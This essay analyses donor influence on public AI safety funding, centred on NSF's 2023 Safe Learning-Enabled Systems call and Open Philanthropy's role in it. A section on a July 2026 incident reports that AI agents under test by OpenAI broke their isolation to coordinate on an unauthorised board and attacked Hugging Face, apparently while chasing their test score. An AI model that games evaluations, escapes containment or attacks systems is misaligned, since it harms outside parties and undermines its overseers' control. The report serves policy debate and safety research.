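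The example also shows that an agency's acceptance proves little about its priorities, since officials could accept while believing the donor's topic is much less valuable than their own. Officials who had planned nothing on the donor's topic must choose between $20 million for stopping agents and $10 million for hospital software. If each dollar spent on a topic does the same amount of good, they should accept whenever they think a dollar for stopping agents does more than half as much good as a dollar for hospital software. With three public dollars to every private one, as NSF's programme may have had, the threshold would be three quarters. The gift would then be less tempting, but it would affect how more public money is spent.

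Tax relief would increase the public's share. If the donor could deduct the whole gift at the 39% rate in Reich's example, the Treasury would lose $3.9 million, so the public would bear $13.9 million of the $20 million and the donor $6.1 million.

A condition can also bind an agency for many years. Andrew Carnegie usually required towns that accepted his library grants to put up 10% of the grant each year in public money, so after ten years a town would have spent as much as he gave and would still have a library to run. Citizens came to want the libraries and demanded that their towns take full responsibility for them, as a donor would hope. But later voters would have inherited a commitment made by an earlier council.

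The matching condition is attractive to donors who want to do the most good per dollar because it can double the money for their topic. Lechterman devotes a chapter of his book to the dilemma effective altruists face over whether to influence political institutions. These institutions affect welfare so much that donors who want to maximise it have a reason to influence them, but doing so risks being undemocratic. Donors who refuse can only try to offset the harm that bad institutions cause.

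### Lawful acceptance and the power to refuse

Defenders of shared funding can reply that nobody has usurped anything, because voters elect a government, the government oversees the officials, and the officials accept the gift under laws that the legislature could change. Lechterman put a version of this reply to Saunders-Hastings, suggesting that if Americans wanted the state to do more in education or health care, they could vote for it, and that by not doing so they arguably approve a large role for donors. Saunders-Hastings answered that communities affected by philanthropy do complain about it, and that approval by national voters or elected officials does not justify dismissing their complaints. She added that large conditional gifts cut public debate short by ruling out options before the people concerned have considered them.

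The reply also cannot rely on the law on gifts, because a gift can be legal and still affect an agency's priorities. Lemos and Charles point out in *Patriotic Philanthropy?* that, to keep policy in the public interest, American federal and state law forbids officials to accept gifts from outsiders, but it lets outsiders pay for projects they want the government to pursue. For example, a donor may not buy a programme officer a car but may offer $10 million to the officer's programme.

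Lawful acceptance weakens the influence complaint. If a legislature had debated research on stopping AI agents and voted to match private gifts for it, there would be little left to object to. A general power to accept gifts is much weaker authority, because the voters and legislators who approved it may never have considered the topic. The accountability complaint still applies to the donor but not to the officials, whom voters can punish through the government that oversees them. The openness complaint still applies fully, since officials can follow every legal procedure without publishing what they discussed with the donor.

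Officials can also refuse. In 1925 the regents of the University of Wisconsin banned the university from accepting any gift from a foundation, a decision that Reich says now seems unimaginable. The power to refuse weakens the influence complaint but does not remove it. In the example, refusing costs the agency $10 million of extra research, and an agency that hopes for more gifts may lose those too. The power to refuse is a good answer to the accountability complaint for public money, because an official who could have refused cannot blame the donor for how the agency spent its own $10 million. It does not help with openness, because an agency that turns down an offer or negotiates a softer condition has little reason to announce it.

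Donors may be more accountable than Reich allows. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to him in Boston Review by an author who had recently gone to work at a foundation, defines accountability as vulnerability to the opinions and potential control of others. Federal judges, like donors, are not elected, but they care about their reputations and worry about how legislators will react. The reply argues that foundations are more exposed than judges, because legislators can change the rules that govern foundations and the tax authorities oversee them.

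The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026 supports this view, since it shows that a movement's donors can attract powerful enemies. But the administration attacked the movement for its beliefs and associations, and did not identify a research grant that had gone wrong. Facing political anger is a poor substitute for being held to account for mistakes. Mistakes are also unusually hard to identify in this field, because if no catastrophe happens, the donors' research may have prevented it, or there may never have been any danger. Elections don't solve that problem, so officials who chose the same topic without a donor would be almost as hard to hold to account.

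### Lobbies, companies and professors

Donors are not the only group with more influence over public agencies than the average voter, but that is no reason to accept their extra influence. Companies lobby the agencies, and prominent academics advise them. The foundation employee who replied to Reich argued that the real problem is wealth. Rich individuals can also use their money to affect policy, without having to disclose what they do or obey the limits on direct lobbying that apply to foundations. Saunders-Hastings herself hints that other influences may be worse than philanthropy.

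A more persuasive defence is that donors can correct an existing imbalance. If companies push agencies towards profitable topics, a gift for research that no company wants could bring the agenda closer to what citizens would choose with an equal say. Saunders-Hastings accepts that powerful economic interests often capture public institutions, and she thinks voluntary action may sometimes give people more control than an unresponsive government does. The objection to donor influence may therefore fail in some cases, depending on whose influence the gift offsets. This defence suits a donor with no commercial stake much better than it suits Anthropic or Microsoft. Researchers who study discrimination would also still have a grievance if the donors who care about their subject have much less to give.

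Having many donors does not make their influence democratic. Saunders-Hastings calls giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and decide together where it goes, "not democratic bodies but highly deliberative aristocratic ones". The same could be said of a movement whose members carefully debate how to do the most good, if the people affected by their decisions have no part in the debate.

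The objection that donors are unaccountable can easily apply too broadly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a parody of *Just Giving*, turns Reich's charges against his own profession and calls scholarly literature "an unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". Nobody elects authors, and few people want to regulate them as a threat to democracy. But an author can change what an agency funds only by persuading somebody, and officials can drop the argument as soon as they stop believing it. A matching gift can change the agency's choice without persuading anyone that the topic matters more, and its condition still binds the agency after officials change their minds. The objection therefore still applies to conditional gifts but is much weaker against donors who only publish their views.

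A donor who pays for the studies that officials read is somewhere in between. The officials can still reject the conclusions, but they may not know that other questions went unstudied for lack of money. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2020) argues that the rich have quietly undermined democracy by buying their way into academic and scientific institutions. If she is right, some of the professors who advise an agency may depend on the same donors who offer it money, and officials could mistake the professors' agreement with those donors for independent support. Comparing donors with lobbies and professors does not resolve the complaint about openness either, because officials need to know who paid for advice before they can judge how independent it is.

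## The case for the donors

Defenders of the donors ask what governments would have done about AI safety without donor support. They argue that hardly anyone else was paying for alignment research and that foundations can take risks officials avoid. They also argue that governments lacked people able to judge the work, and that donors with other ideas can fund those ideas themselves. A reader could accept any of these arguments and reject the rest. Some defenders now add that the events of 2026 proved the donors right.

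### Neglect

Coefficient Giving argues partly from economics. Other people often bear some of the damage from an unsafe product, so the company that sells it has less reason to spend on safety than the public would like. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that "well-targeted philanthropy often responds to socially important market failures", and gives AI as a case where firms have weak commercial reasons to invest in safety. Tuna made the same point in an interview that Observer quoted, saying that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but "there aren't comparable incentives to ensure these systems are deployed and integrated safely".

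Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that when Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, "very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks from rapid AI progress". He says its grants "jumpstarted" the field. This is a donor's account of its own success, and it concerns other philanthropists, so it does not establish that governments were absent.

Governments did pay for related work. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started the Assured Autonomy programme to show that vehicles and other machines with learning components would operate safely. It called such machines "learning-enabled", six years before NSF used the phrase in the title of its call. In 2019 DARPA started another programme, on defending machine learning against inputs designed to deceive it. That year NSF and Amazon also each promised $10 million for research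 on fairness in AI.

Whether the donors filled a gap depends on the definition of AI safety. If it means preventing any harm from AI systems, public funding came first. If it means making very capable future systems do what people intend, the claim of neglect is much more plausible, since none of these public programmes had that aim. A firm answer would require counting individual grants, because an agency can pay for alignment research under a general heading such as machine learning or robotics.

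Berger made a broader version of the argument in a July 2026 debate with Reich, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* (Coefficient helps to fund the magazine). He argued that markets and elections can both overlook the same people. Those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, for example, cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. AI fits this pattern only partly, because an accident with an American system could hurt Americans, who have a say over American research budgets, as well as foreigners, who do not. Defenders of the donors therefore have to explain why voters would neglect a danger to themselves, perhaps because it seemed remote or because few people had told them about it.

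The argument is weakest when it concludes that a public agency should fund a topic because nobody does. Officials may have passed over alignment because they thought the problem was too vague to study, which was a reasonable opinion in 2015. Neglect is a good reason for donors to spend their own money, because the first grants in an empty field may achieve more than later ones. It is a weaker reason for an agency to add public money, which it must take from other topics that may also be short of funds.

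The field is also less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In October 2025, its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* still described efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded". But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and says the shortage is of people who can find and vet projects. A donor in that position has a practical reason to use a public agency, which already has staff and procedures for awarding grants.

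### Discovery

Reich objects to foundations as unaccountable power, but he also defends them with what he calls the discovery argument, set out in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Citizens may agree on an aim, such as better schooling, without knowing which policy would achieve it, and conditions keep changing, so a democracy should try many approaches. Experiments have to be able to fail, but voters punish officials who waste money on failures, and companies cannot wait long for results. Foundations answer to neither voters nor customers, so they can pay for experiments that take decades. Because donors differ, they are also likely to try different things.

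On this account, a foundation's lack of accountability is useful only while it is testing a project. Governments and markets have far more money than any foundation, so a foundation succeeds when one of them takes over what it has tried. Reich's examples include Pell Grants, which help poorer Americans pay for college, and the 911 emergency number. Until then, the foundation is seeking public support for the project and should serve democratic government. Reich thinks the argument cannot justify foundations that last forever, and he doubts that it justifies all their tax advantages.

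Alignment research in 2015 suited this model well. It was unpopular, any benefit was far off, and Berger recalls that the funding "felt highly speculative at the time". But Reich's claim that governments are bad at experiments is less convincing here than for schools. He concedes that a democratic government can invest in basic research with uncertain outcomes by funding universities, and NSF exists to do that. A defender would have to add that agencies are cautious even about research, perhaps because reviewers prefer established fields.

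In a jointly funded call, public money arrives during the experiment rather than after it. This alone does not conflict with Reich's model, because Carnegie's libraries, his favourite example, also required public money from the start. But a town usually paid only a tenth of Carnegie's grant each year, whereas Open Philanthropy may have supplied just a quarter of the money for NSF's 2023 programme. If so, taxpayers would bear most of the cost of failure, which Reich wants private donors to bear.

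Defenders can answer that the trial had already taken place, since donors had paid for AI safety research for about eight years before NSF's call. Some of the early projects grew quickly. The MATS training scheme began as a side project with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. This growth shows that donors could attract people to the field, but it is little evidence that their research made any AI system safer. Reich wants social scientists to carry out demanding reviews of foundation projects, and those reviews would have to assess whether the research made AI systems safer.

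Even a good review might not show whether the programme was working, because Coefficient expects most of its grants to fail. Berger told Reich that much of its work is "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of grants produce the value of the whole portfolio. If the 18 or so awards that NSF planned had the same odds, the chance of at least one great success would be about 17%. A sensible programme would therefore usually look like a failure, and officials could not easily tell whether to stop it or wait.

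NSF's programme was therefore closer to a trial at mostly public expense than to the adoption of something donors had already tested. It did keep one feature that Reich values, because NSF offered the money for only two years and could then drop the topic. He also told Berger that the more a philanthropist is tempted to change public policy or build up the state's capacity, the greater the danger of becoming a "plutocratic force". He would accept such work if a democratic public or legislature ultimately approved it, but it was officials who accepted the 2023 gift.

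Reich's critics in Boston Review accepted parts of the argument. *Perpetual Giving Machines* suggests that it "either proves too little or too much", but that it gains strength from legislators' tendency to favour the present. That tendency fairly describes how politicians treated advanced AI before 2022. Nee, in *Whither Big Philanthropy*, expected some foundation leaders to object that government no longer expands what foundations have tested. If they are right, a donor who waits for the end of a trial may wait for ever, and it is reasonable to bring an agency in early, although the agency then commits itself before there is much evidence.

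### Expertise

Defenders argue that governments could write better funding calls and choose better projects with the donors' help. Anyone writing a call has to know which problems are open, which terms researchers use and which results would count as progress. A proposal to make a system's stated reasons match its real ones may sound convincing to a reader who does not know how earlier attempts failed. Defenders say few officials had this knowledge, while the donors had spent years acquiring it or finding people who had it.

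Coefficient's recruitment post makes a similar claim about institutions, that "very little of the commercial, government, and nonprofit infrastructure" needed for rapid change in AI exists. Berger says former MATS fellows make up a "meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. He also describes a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, which suggests that hiring a clever researcher would not be enough. On this view the donors have given governments something they would otherwise have had to build, slowly and in competition with companies that pay far more.

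But in early 2023 the donors had few experts of their own. Open Philanthropy had one person who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, and she had begun making them in November 2022, three months before NSF published its call. It could still draw on grantees and on staff who had written about AI for years. By 2025, when the British programme began, Open Philanthropy's technical team had published its own detailed call, so the argument about expertise fits that programme better. An agency can also get expertise from outside reviewers, as NSF does.

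The weakest step in the donors' case is assuming that people who know a subject well also know how much public money it deserves. A specialist in alignment can say which of two alignment proposals is better, but has no special authority on whether either should take priority over a study of errors in hospital software. Specialists also tend to think their own subject is important, like most people who have spent years on something. There is still a strong case for having specialists review proposals, but a much weaker one for letting them or their funders choose the topic.

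Donors may not agree among themselves on the answers. Open Philanthropy introduced a collection of its staff's writings on AI by saying that it had no "institutional view" and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. Berger has warned colleagues against the common trap for funders "of thinking we have all the answers". These statements make the donors look less dogmatic than their critics suggest. The range of disagreement may be narrower than they imply, however, since Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of the AI work it funds is still aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

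### Pluralism and the Humanity AI coalition

Reich's other defence of foundations is that they keep government from being the only judge of what the public needs. In a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he says foundations can "diminish government orthodoxy" by spreading decisions about public goods among many people. Applied to AI, the argument is that Moskovitz and Tuna do not have a monopoly on defining safety, because anyone who prefers another definition can fund work based on it.

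In October 2025, ten other foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative to give people more say over the technology. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The initiative covers five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security includes driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are part of AI safety in the broad sense.

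The coalition has also funded the donors' critics. In May 2026 it announced more than $18 million from its pooled fund, with $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for a later open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The AI Now Institute received $500,000 for policy research on accountability, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, received the same amount for community-led research. The largest grant, $3 million, supports a project led by Data & Society, a research institute, on how communities can help direct the use of AI. The project will begin with meetings in public libraries.

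Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call in September to American non-profits with community-led projects. The call covers education, labour and culture but leaves out security and democracy, the subjects closest to the dispute over government safety research.

The $500 million is smaller than it first appears. Spread evenly over five years, it is $100 million a year across ten foundations and five broad subjects, while Coefficient alone committed $351 million to AI risk in 2025. Much of it will also pass through the members' separate grant programmes, where it is hard to tell what each would have given anyway. Rival donors existed well before NSF's call. In 2017, Hoffman helped to start a fund for AI ethics with Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and several foundations. These donors had less money for the subject, and none of them was a partner in the call.

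The pluralism argument is weakest on that last point, because a variety of donors in society does not guarantee a variety of donors in any one government programme. Both private partners on the 2023 call drew on the same fortune, and the organisations that Humanity AI named in May 2026 are all outside government. Giving a separate institute $500,000 to study something else does little to answer the objection that the call defined safety too narrowly, because the call still directs public money. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* allows only that pluralism and discovery may "mitigate somewhat the harm" that plutocratic institutions do in a democracy.

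Future donors may be numerous but have fairly similar views. Berger estimated in the debate that the OpenAI Foundation and people connected with Anthropic could together hold about $400 billion for philanthropy. He expected well under half of the new donors to defer to organisations such as his, but noted that both companies have distinctive views about the future of the world. Effective altruists disagree among themselves more than their critics allow. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement, in which 61% would have spent its resources on present suffering and 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has since grown.

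Berger also defends pluralism as a matter of personal freedom. He sees large-scale giving as the same kind of act as a small donation, since both express a person's idea of a better world, and he thinks Reich demands too much public justification for it. Reich answered that Bill Gates saw a documentary on a social studies curriculum while exercising and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but not the money to act on them. His reply is stronger when applied to public programmes than to private grants. A donor who pays a university directly to study alignment is expressing a view with private money, but when the donor's money helps to decide what an agency studies, other citizens are paying for that view too.

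### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated separately, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

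Defenders of the donors have good reason to cite this case. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which is a real example of a system pursuing a score in a way its makers did not intend. The harm also fell on another company, as one would expect from the market-failure argument. Singer, who says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the movement's focus on extinction, now thinks that controlling AI "is no longer a long-term question".

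The attack is much weaker evidence for the larger fears. Nobody died, and the agents' apparent interest in a test score is far from the seizure of power that some donors fear. The attack also suggests an ordinary failure of computer security, which an engineer could have tried to prevent without any view on existential risk. It does not show that donor-funded research would have stopped it. It does support funding research on keeping agents within their limits, but an agency could reach that conclusion from the incident reports alone.

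Defenders will say METR's part in the investigation shows that the donors' long support for the field helped to ensure that skilled investigators were available when something went wrong. Critics will see the same circle of people funding the field, staffing it and confirming its warnings. After several of Coefficient's AI strategists left in 2025, Berger's letter named METR as one of the organisations that offer an excellent home for such work. However, the two companies had disclosed the attack first.

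The critics' main answer is that being right about a risk does not entitle someone to set the public agenda. If a resident correctly predicts a flood, the town should listen to her, and the council should probably consult her about the next one, but she should not control the drainage budget, even if she offers to pay a quarter of it. The council must still weigh flooding against fire and road repairs on behalf of people who may judge those risks differently. If Lechterman is right, this answer becomes stronger as the danger grows.

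Defenders can reply that if donors had waited until most voters were worried enough to approve, the field might have started years later. Berger stresses that early work on AI safety compounds, because researchers trained in 2019 could train others and were ready when the technology improved. This is a good defence of the private grants that began in 2015, which needed no public vote. It is a weaker defence of the 2023 call, because the donors could have kept funding the research alone.

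Since the attack, officials who have read the incident reports have their own reasons to pay for research on controlling agents, so a donor who offered to match that spending today would probably redirect less public money than one would have in 2023.

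## The National Science Foundation's 2023 call and who shaped it

NSF posted its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF 23-562) on 27 February 2023, offering $10 million a year for two years. Each year it could make up to five "Foundation" awards of at most $800,000 and up to four "Synergy" awards of at most $1.5 million. The programme was very small for NSF, which was spending about $8.5 billion a year, but large for AI safety. An estimate then circulating among effective altruists put worldwide spending on the field in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. How much public money the donors redirected in 2023 depends on what NSF would have done without them.

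### Two names and one source of money

The call's two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, probably made a single gift. Open Philanthropy recorded that it had "recommended" $5 million for NSF, which was to "regrant the funds" to research projects. It used "recommended" when it chose a grant and somebody else, usually Good Ventures, paid. For example, Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* (2023), from the month before the call, records a $114,000 grant to a university laboratory made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If the NSF gift worked the same way, Open Philanthropy advised and Good Ventures paid, so the $5 million was their joint contribution.

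Two smaller pieces of evidence fit this reading. An NSF award abstract, copied by the commercial site FindGrants, mentions a partnership with Open Philanthropy but not Good Ventures, and Good Ventures has no staff who could have arranged a second gift. However, NSF listed the partners as separate legal bodies, Open Philanthropy Project LLC and Good Ventures Foundation, and suggested that researchers thank both for "funds provided to the National Science Foundation". That would be correct for one gift or two, so a separate payment from Good Ventures is possible but unlikely.

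The $5 million was probably part of the $20 million, since NSF wrote that it would invest $20 million in total and that the partners' money came to it first. In that case NSF supplied $15 million, and the private money would have paid for four or five of the 18 planned awards. If the gift was additional, the private share was a fifth of $25 million. Either way, the public paid for most of the programme. NSF named the partners again when it announced the first awards, but did not say how they had divided the cost.

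### A year of negotiation

Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, announced the call to other safety researchers online. He wrote that it came "after a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support had been "essential to creating this opportunity". He did not name the negotiators, and they are not named in NSF's call or Open Philanthropy's grant record, so it is unclear whether Hendrycks was one of them.

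The NSF staff most likely to have helped shape the call are the four programme officers listed as its contacts. Jie Yang worked in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar in Computing and Communication Foundations, and David Corman in Computer and Network Systems. Michael Littman, a Brown University professor on temporary assignment as head of Information and Intelligent Systems, called it NSF's "home base for AI and machine learning" in FedScoop's *Q&A*. Three of the four contacts therefore worked outside the agency's main AI division. NSF's programme officers normally write its calls, but the contact list does not prove who wrote this one.

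If the talks lasted a year, they began in early 2022, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so the public alarm that followed cannot have prompted them. Either Open Philanthropy approached the agency or officials who already wanted such a programme sought a partner, and the word "negotiation" is consistent with both.

NSF had taken private money before. It had shared the cost of research on fairness in AI with Amazon, and a USC notice lists the Simons Foundation, Capital One and Intel, along with two federal bodies, as partners in NSF's programme of national AI research institutes. Those partners had different interests, whereas Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had only one private source of money and no other federal agency.

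The researchers who won the grants later gave a different account of the programme's origin. In *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) reported on a February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for the programme's investigators and other safety researchers. They wrote that the need for safe operation in control and robotics "was the catalyst" for the programme, and they mentioned the private partners only as partners. Yang, Banerjee and Littman all attended. The workshop report is not an official history, and the researchers who wrote it had good reason to emphasise their own specialities. Both accounts could be true, however, if NSF chose the subject because of engineers' worries about robots and vehicles, and Open Philanthropy's offer then prompted it to launch the programme.

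### The campaign for a different NSF programme

In early 2022 some effective altruists also tried to interest NSF in AI safety through its Convergence Accelerator, a programme that chooses a few themes and funds teams to work on them. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, drew attention to the request on an email list about AI safety careers. An appeal on the movement's main online forum then asked readers to fill in a short form, after which the organisers would ask them for "a few quick, coordinated actions" before the 28 February deadline. The organisers hoped NSF would choose AI safety as a theme and add millions of dollars to the money available.

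Responding to the request was a form of persuasion, which is much easier to defend than a matching gift because anyone may respond and officials remain free to ignore even a good argument. Coordination can still mislead officials, who may take thirty similar letters for thirty independent opinions. One supporter went further and suggested using the responses to persuade NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its answers. The supporter's reasoning was that most alignment researchers agreed it was useful and that it was hard to do badly.

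There is no documented link between this campaign and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. When Hendrycks announced the call, a reader asked whether it came from the Convergence Accelerator, and the reply was that it almost certainly did not, because the accelerator had not yet finished choosing its topics. The campaign's deadline fell 364 days before NSF posted the call, about when a year of negotiation would have begun. But the timing is the only sign of a link, and the two efforts could easily have involved different people at NSF.

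Some members of the movement opposed the campaign. One objected that alignment research had plenty of money but too few good applicants. At least four groups of donors were already looking for ways to spend faster, and the Convergence Accelerator's budget was only $12.5 million. The critic expected NSF's reviewers to have "many prestigious qualifications" but little understanding of the problem, and predicted that researchers in neighbouring fields would relabel their existing work as safety, win the grants and dilute the field, as had happened, in the critic's view, with AI ethics.

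Another opponent knew several people in the field who had taken government money and believed they all regretted it because it had distorted their research. This person thought agencies like NSF had derailed nanotechnology in the same way. The commenter also worried that prestigious research on the harm AGI might do could make governments want AGI sooner, and thought that publishing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have been a mistake. Others cited federally funded experiments that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them. One imagined universities adopting the field's current ideas too early and then taking years to give them up.

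Supporters replied that status mattered more than money, because other academics take an NSF grant as a sign that a subject is respectable, and policymakers are more likely to trust research approved by people outside the movement. They also pointed out that the 2019 update of the national strategic plan for AI research already discussed systems with wrongly specified goals, long-term safety and "value-alignment".

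The donors' academic critics fear that a private movement captured a public agency's agenda, but these opponents feared the reverse. Their forecast about relabelled research was fairly accurate in one respect. Alur and colleagues reported that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods and the engineering of computer-controlled machines. Whether that diluted the field or improved it depends on how broadly one defines AI safety. The argument also shows that the movement had no agreed plan for NSF. Open Philanthropy may have had one, but the people arguing on the forum did not speak for it.

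### Where the wording came from

The wording of the call is the best available evidence of who influenced it, because two groups of researchers had been writing about unsafe machines in different terms. Alignment researchers worry about what a capable system is trying to do, while researchers in verification and control worry about whether a machine stays within limits its designers have written down.

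In its list of undesirable behaviours, NSF distinguished "overt blunders" such as crashes from silent failures, including "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a program might become very good at closing customer complaints without solving them. Alignment researchers study this failure because more capable systems could do more damage in the same way. Control engineers know that a machine can satisfy a badly written specification, but they would be less likely to describe it as competently pursuing an objective.

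The opening sentence is even closer to alignment research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks published with three co-authors in 2021, begins by observing that machine learning systems are growing rapidly in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. NSF's call begins with the same three observations in the same order. It then asks for systems that are robust to extreme events and for ways of monitoring them, which are also the paper's first two subjects. Somebody who worked on the call had very probably read that paper. It could have been a programme officer preparing to write about an unfamiliar field, which would be proper, or a negotiator who sent NSF some draft text, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone.

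The rest of the vocabulary is mostly older, like DARPA's term "learning-enabled". NSF already ran a programme called Formal Methods in the Field, which brought specialists in mathematical proof together with people who build computer systems to produce designs with provable guarantees. The new call asked for the same kind of evidence and listed program analysis, synthesis, simulation and verification among the suitable techniques. Applicants also had to state the environmental assumptions under which their system would be safe. For example, a proof that a drone will avoid collisions may hold only in winds below a certain speed.

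| NSF's wording | Where it mainly comes from | What it meant for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Alignment research | One example of undesirable behaviour |
| Interpreting "the internal logic of learned models" | Research on interpretability, much of it by people concerned with alignment | Useful "in some instances" |
| "tail risks" and "unknown unknowns" | Finance, engineering and defence; also common in AI safety | Named as concerns that a proposal might address |
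| "environmental assumptions" and "safety specifications" | Control engineering and formal verification | Assumptions required in every proposal |
| "simulation, prototyping, and integration" with real systems | Engineering | Validation plan required in every proposal |

The difference in the last column probably mattered more to applicants than where each phrase came from. The phrases from alignment research describe things that can go wrong or methods that may sometimes help, while the engineering phrases set conditions, and NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the sections those conditions required. A specialist in power grid safety could win a grant without addressing interpretability, but a theorist studying whether future systems might deceive their makers had to set out a safety plan for a learning-enabled system, explain how to test it, and for the larger awards run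 experiments on a real one. NSF also wanted methods that would apply to state-of-the-art systems, but it did not ask applicants to explain how their results would carry over to far more capable ones, which would have favoured people who already expect catastrophe.

NSF's officials described the programme in engineering terms too. Federal News Network described it as an attempt to apply lessons from building bridges and aeroplanes to software. Littman told the network that the problem was to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data. In his FedScoop interview he was "very, very skeptical" that current language models could solve problems that people had not already discussed, and he wanted NSF to keep supporting older approaches based on logic and rules. FedScoop called the partners "effective altruism-affiliated philanthropies", but Littman's remarks do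 not suggest that he had adopted the movement's view of AI.

The investigators read the call in the same way. NSF had written that "system safety" requires more than accuracy. Alur and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word, but replaced "system safety" with "safety of autonomous systems" and "extreme events" with "unexpected situations". The grantees had turned a general statement into one about robots and vehicles, perhaps without noticing.

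NSF's description of the programme does not use the words alignment, catastrophe or extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research that it ran alone, begins with the prospect of human-level AI within a decade and warns that AI systems "could be misaligned". NSF may have insisted on its own language, or Open Philanthropy may have been content to leave its fears out of a document aimed at professors who might not share them. The donor's call also came two years later, when talk of human-level AI was more respectable. Whatever the reason, an applicant in 2023 could have accepted everything in NSF's text without holding any of the views in Open Philanthropy's call.

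Influence that began before the negotiation is harder to rule out. Wrongly specified goals were already a federal concern in the 2019 strategic plan, so NSF did not need a donor to introduce the idea. But the idea may have reached the plan through researchers whom Open Philanthropy and others had been funding since 2015.

### What NSF ruled out

NSF excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", meaning people who try to trick or break into a system. This would be surprising if Open Philanthropy had dictated the scope. The January 2023 grant to Santa Cruz paid two graduate students to work on such attacks, and Good Ventures listed it under Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and his co-authors had also treated deliberate attacks as a central problem.

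The most plausible explanation is that NSF has long had a separate programme for computer security, now called *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*, and agencies usually try not to invite the same work under two headings. If that is the reason, NSF put its internal boundaries ahead of a subject its partner was funding elsewhere. Open Philanthropy may not have minded, since it could go on funding such work directly. The subject soon returned at the 2025 workshop, where one of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

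NSF also excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Hendrycks presented this to safety researchers as a rule against "capabilities externalities", their term for safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful and so may bring the danger sooner. Only people who worry about advanced AI have that concern, so if NSF shared it, the exclusion would be strong evidence of their influence.

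But another reader pointed out that NSF's exclusion was narrower, ruling out work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent. A project that gave a model a better understanding of its own situation, or that produced tools more useful for building powerful systems than for controlling them, would still have been eligible. An engineer with no fear of advanced AI would also want the exclusion, because without it almost any machine learning project could be presented as safety research. Both sides could therefore read their own purpose into the wording.

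Researchers in AI ethics had more reason to feel left out. NSF's list of safety notions included robustness, reliability under uncertainty and reliability under human error, but not fairness or privacy, although the call named criminal justice as one of the fields where learning-enabled systems were in use. The list was open-ended, and at least one project in the first round promised to help prevent discrimination. Still, the programme was designed for systems that fail to meet their specifications. The call offered very little to critics of surveillance, who might object to a face-recognition camera that met its specification by correctly identifying everyone at a demonstration.

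The scope was therefore narrow, but not in the way the critics describe. It was close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Engineering Conception, which defines safety research by its methods, and some distance from the Catastrophic Conception. NSF and Amazon had already funded research on fairness, so NSF may have left it out for the same reason it left out security. The text can be explained without assuming that the donors caused the omission, though a donor with different interests might have asked NSF to correct it.

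### What the partners could see and do

NSF wrote that it would manage the review and choose the awards, while the partners would "only observe the review process". The partners could read the proposals, the reviewers' comments with names removed, and the panel summaries. NSF made no exception for rejected proposals, so the partners could presumably see those too.

The call could show Open Philanthropy which American academics wanted to work on safety, what they proposed to do and what independent experts thought of their plans, all of which is valuable to a grantmaker. NSF also agreed to share the projects' annual and final reports after the awards. This information would not have changed which proposals NSF chose, but it might have affected who later received private money.

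NSF barred employees of both partners from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The ban did not cover people who only held Open Philanthropy grants. Excluding them might have disqualified many of the best-informed applicants in a small field. NSF also applied its usual rule against voluntary cost sharing, which forbids applicants from promising extra money of their own to strengthen a proposal, so a donor could not help a favoured applicant by adding a second gift to the application.

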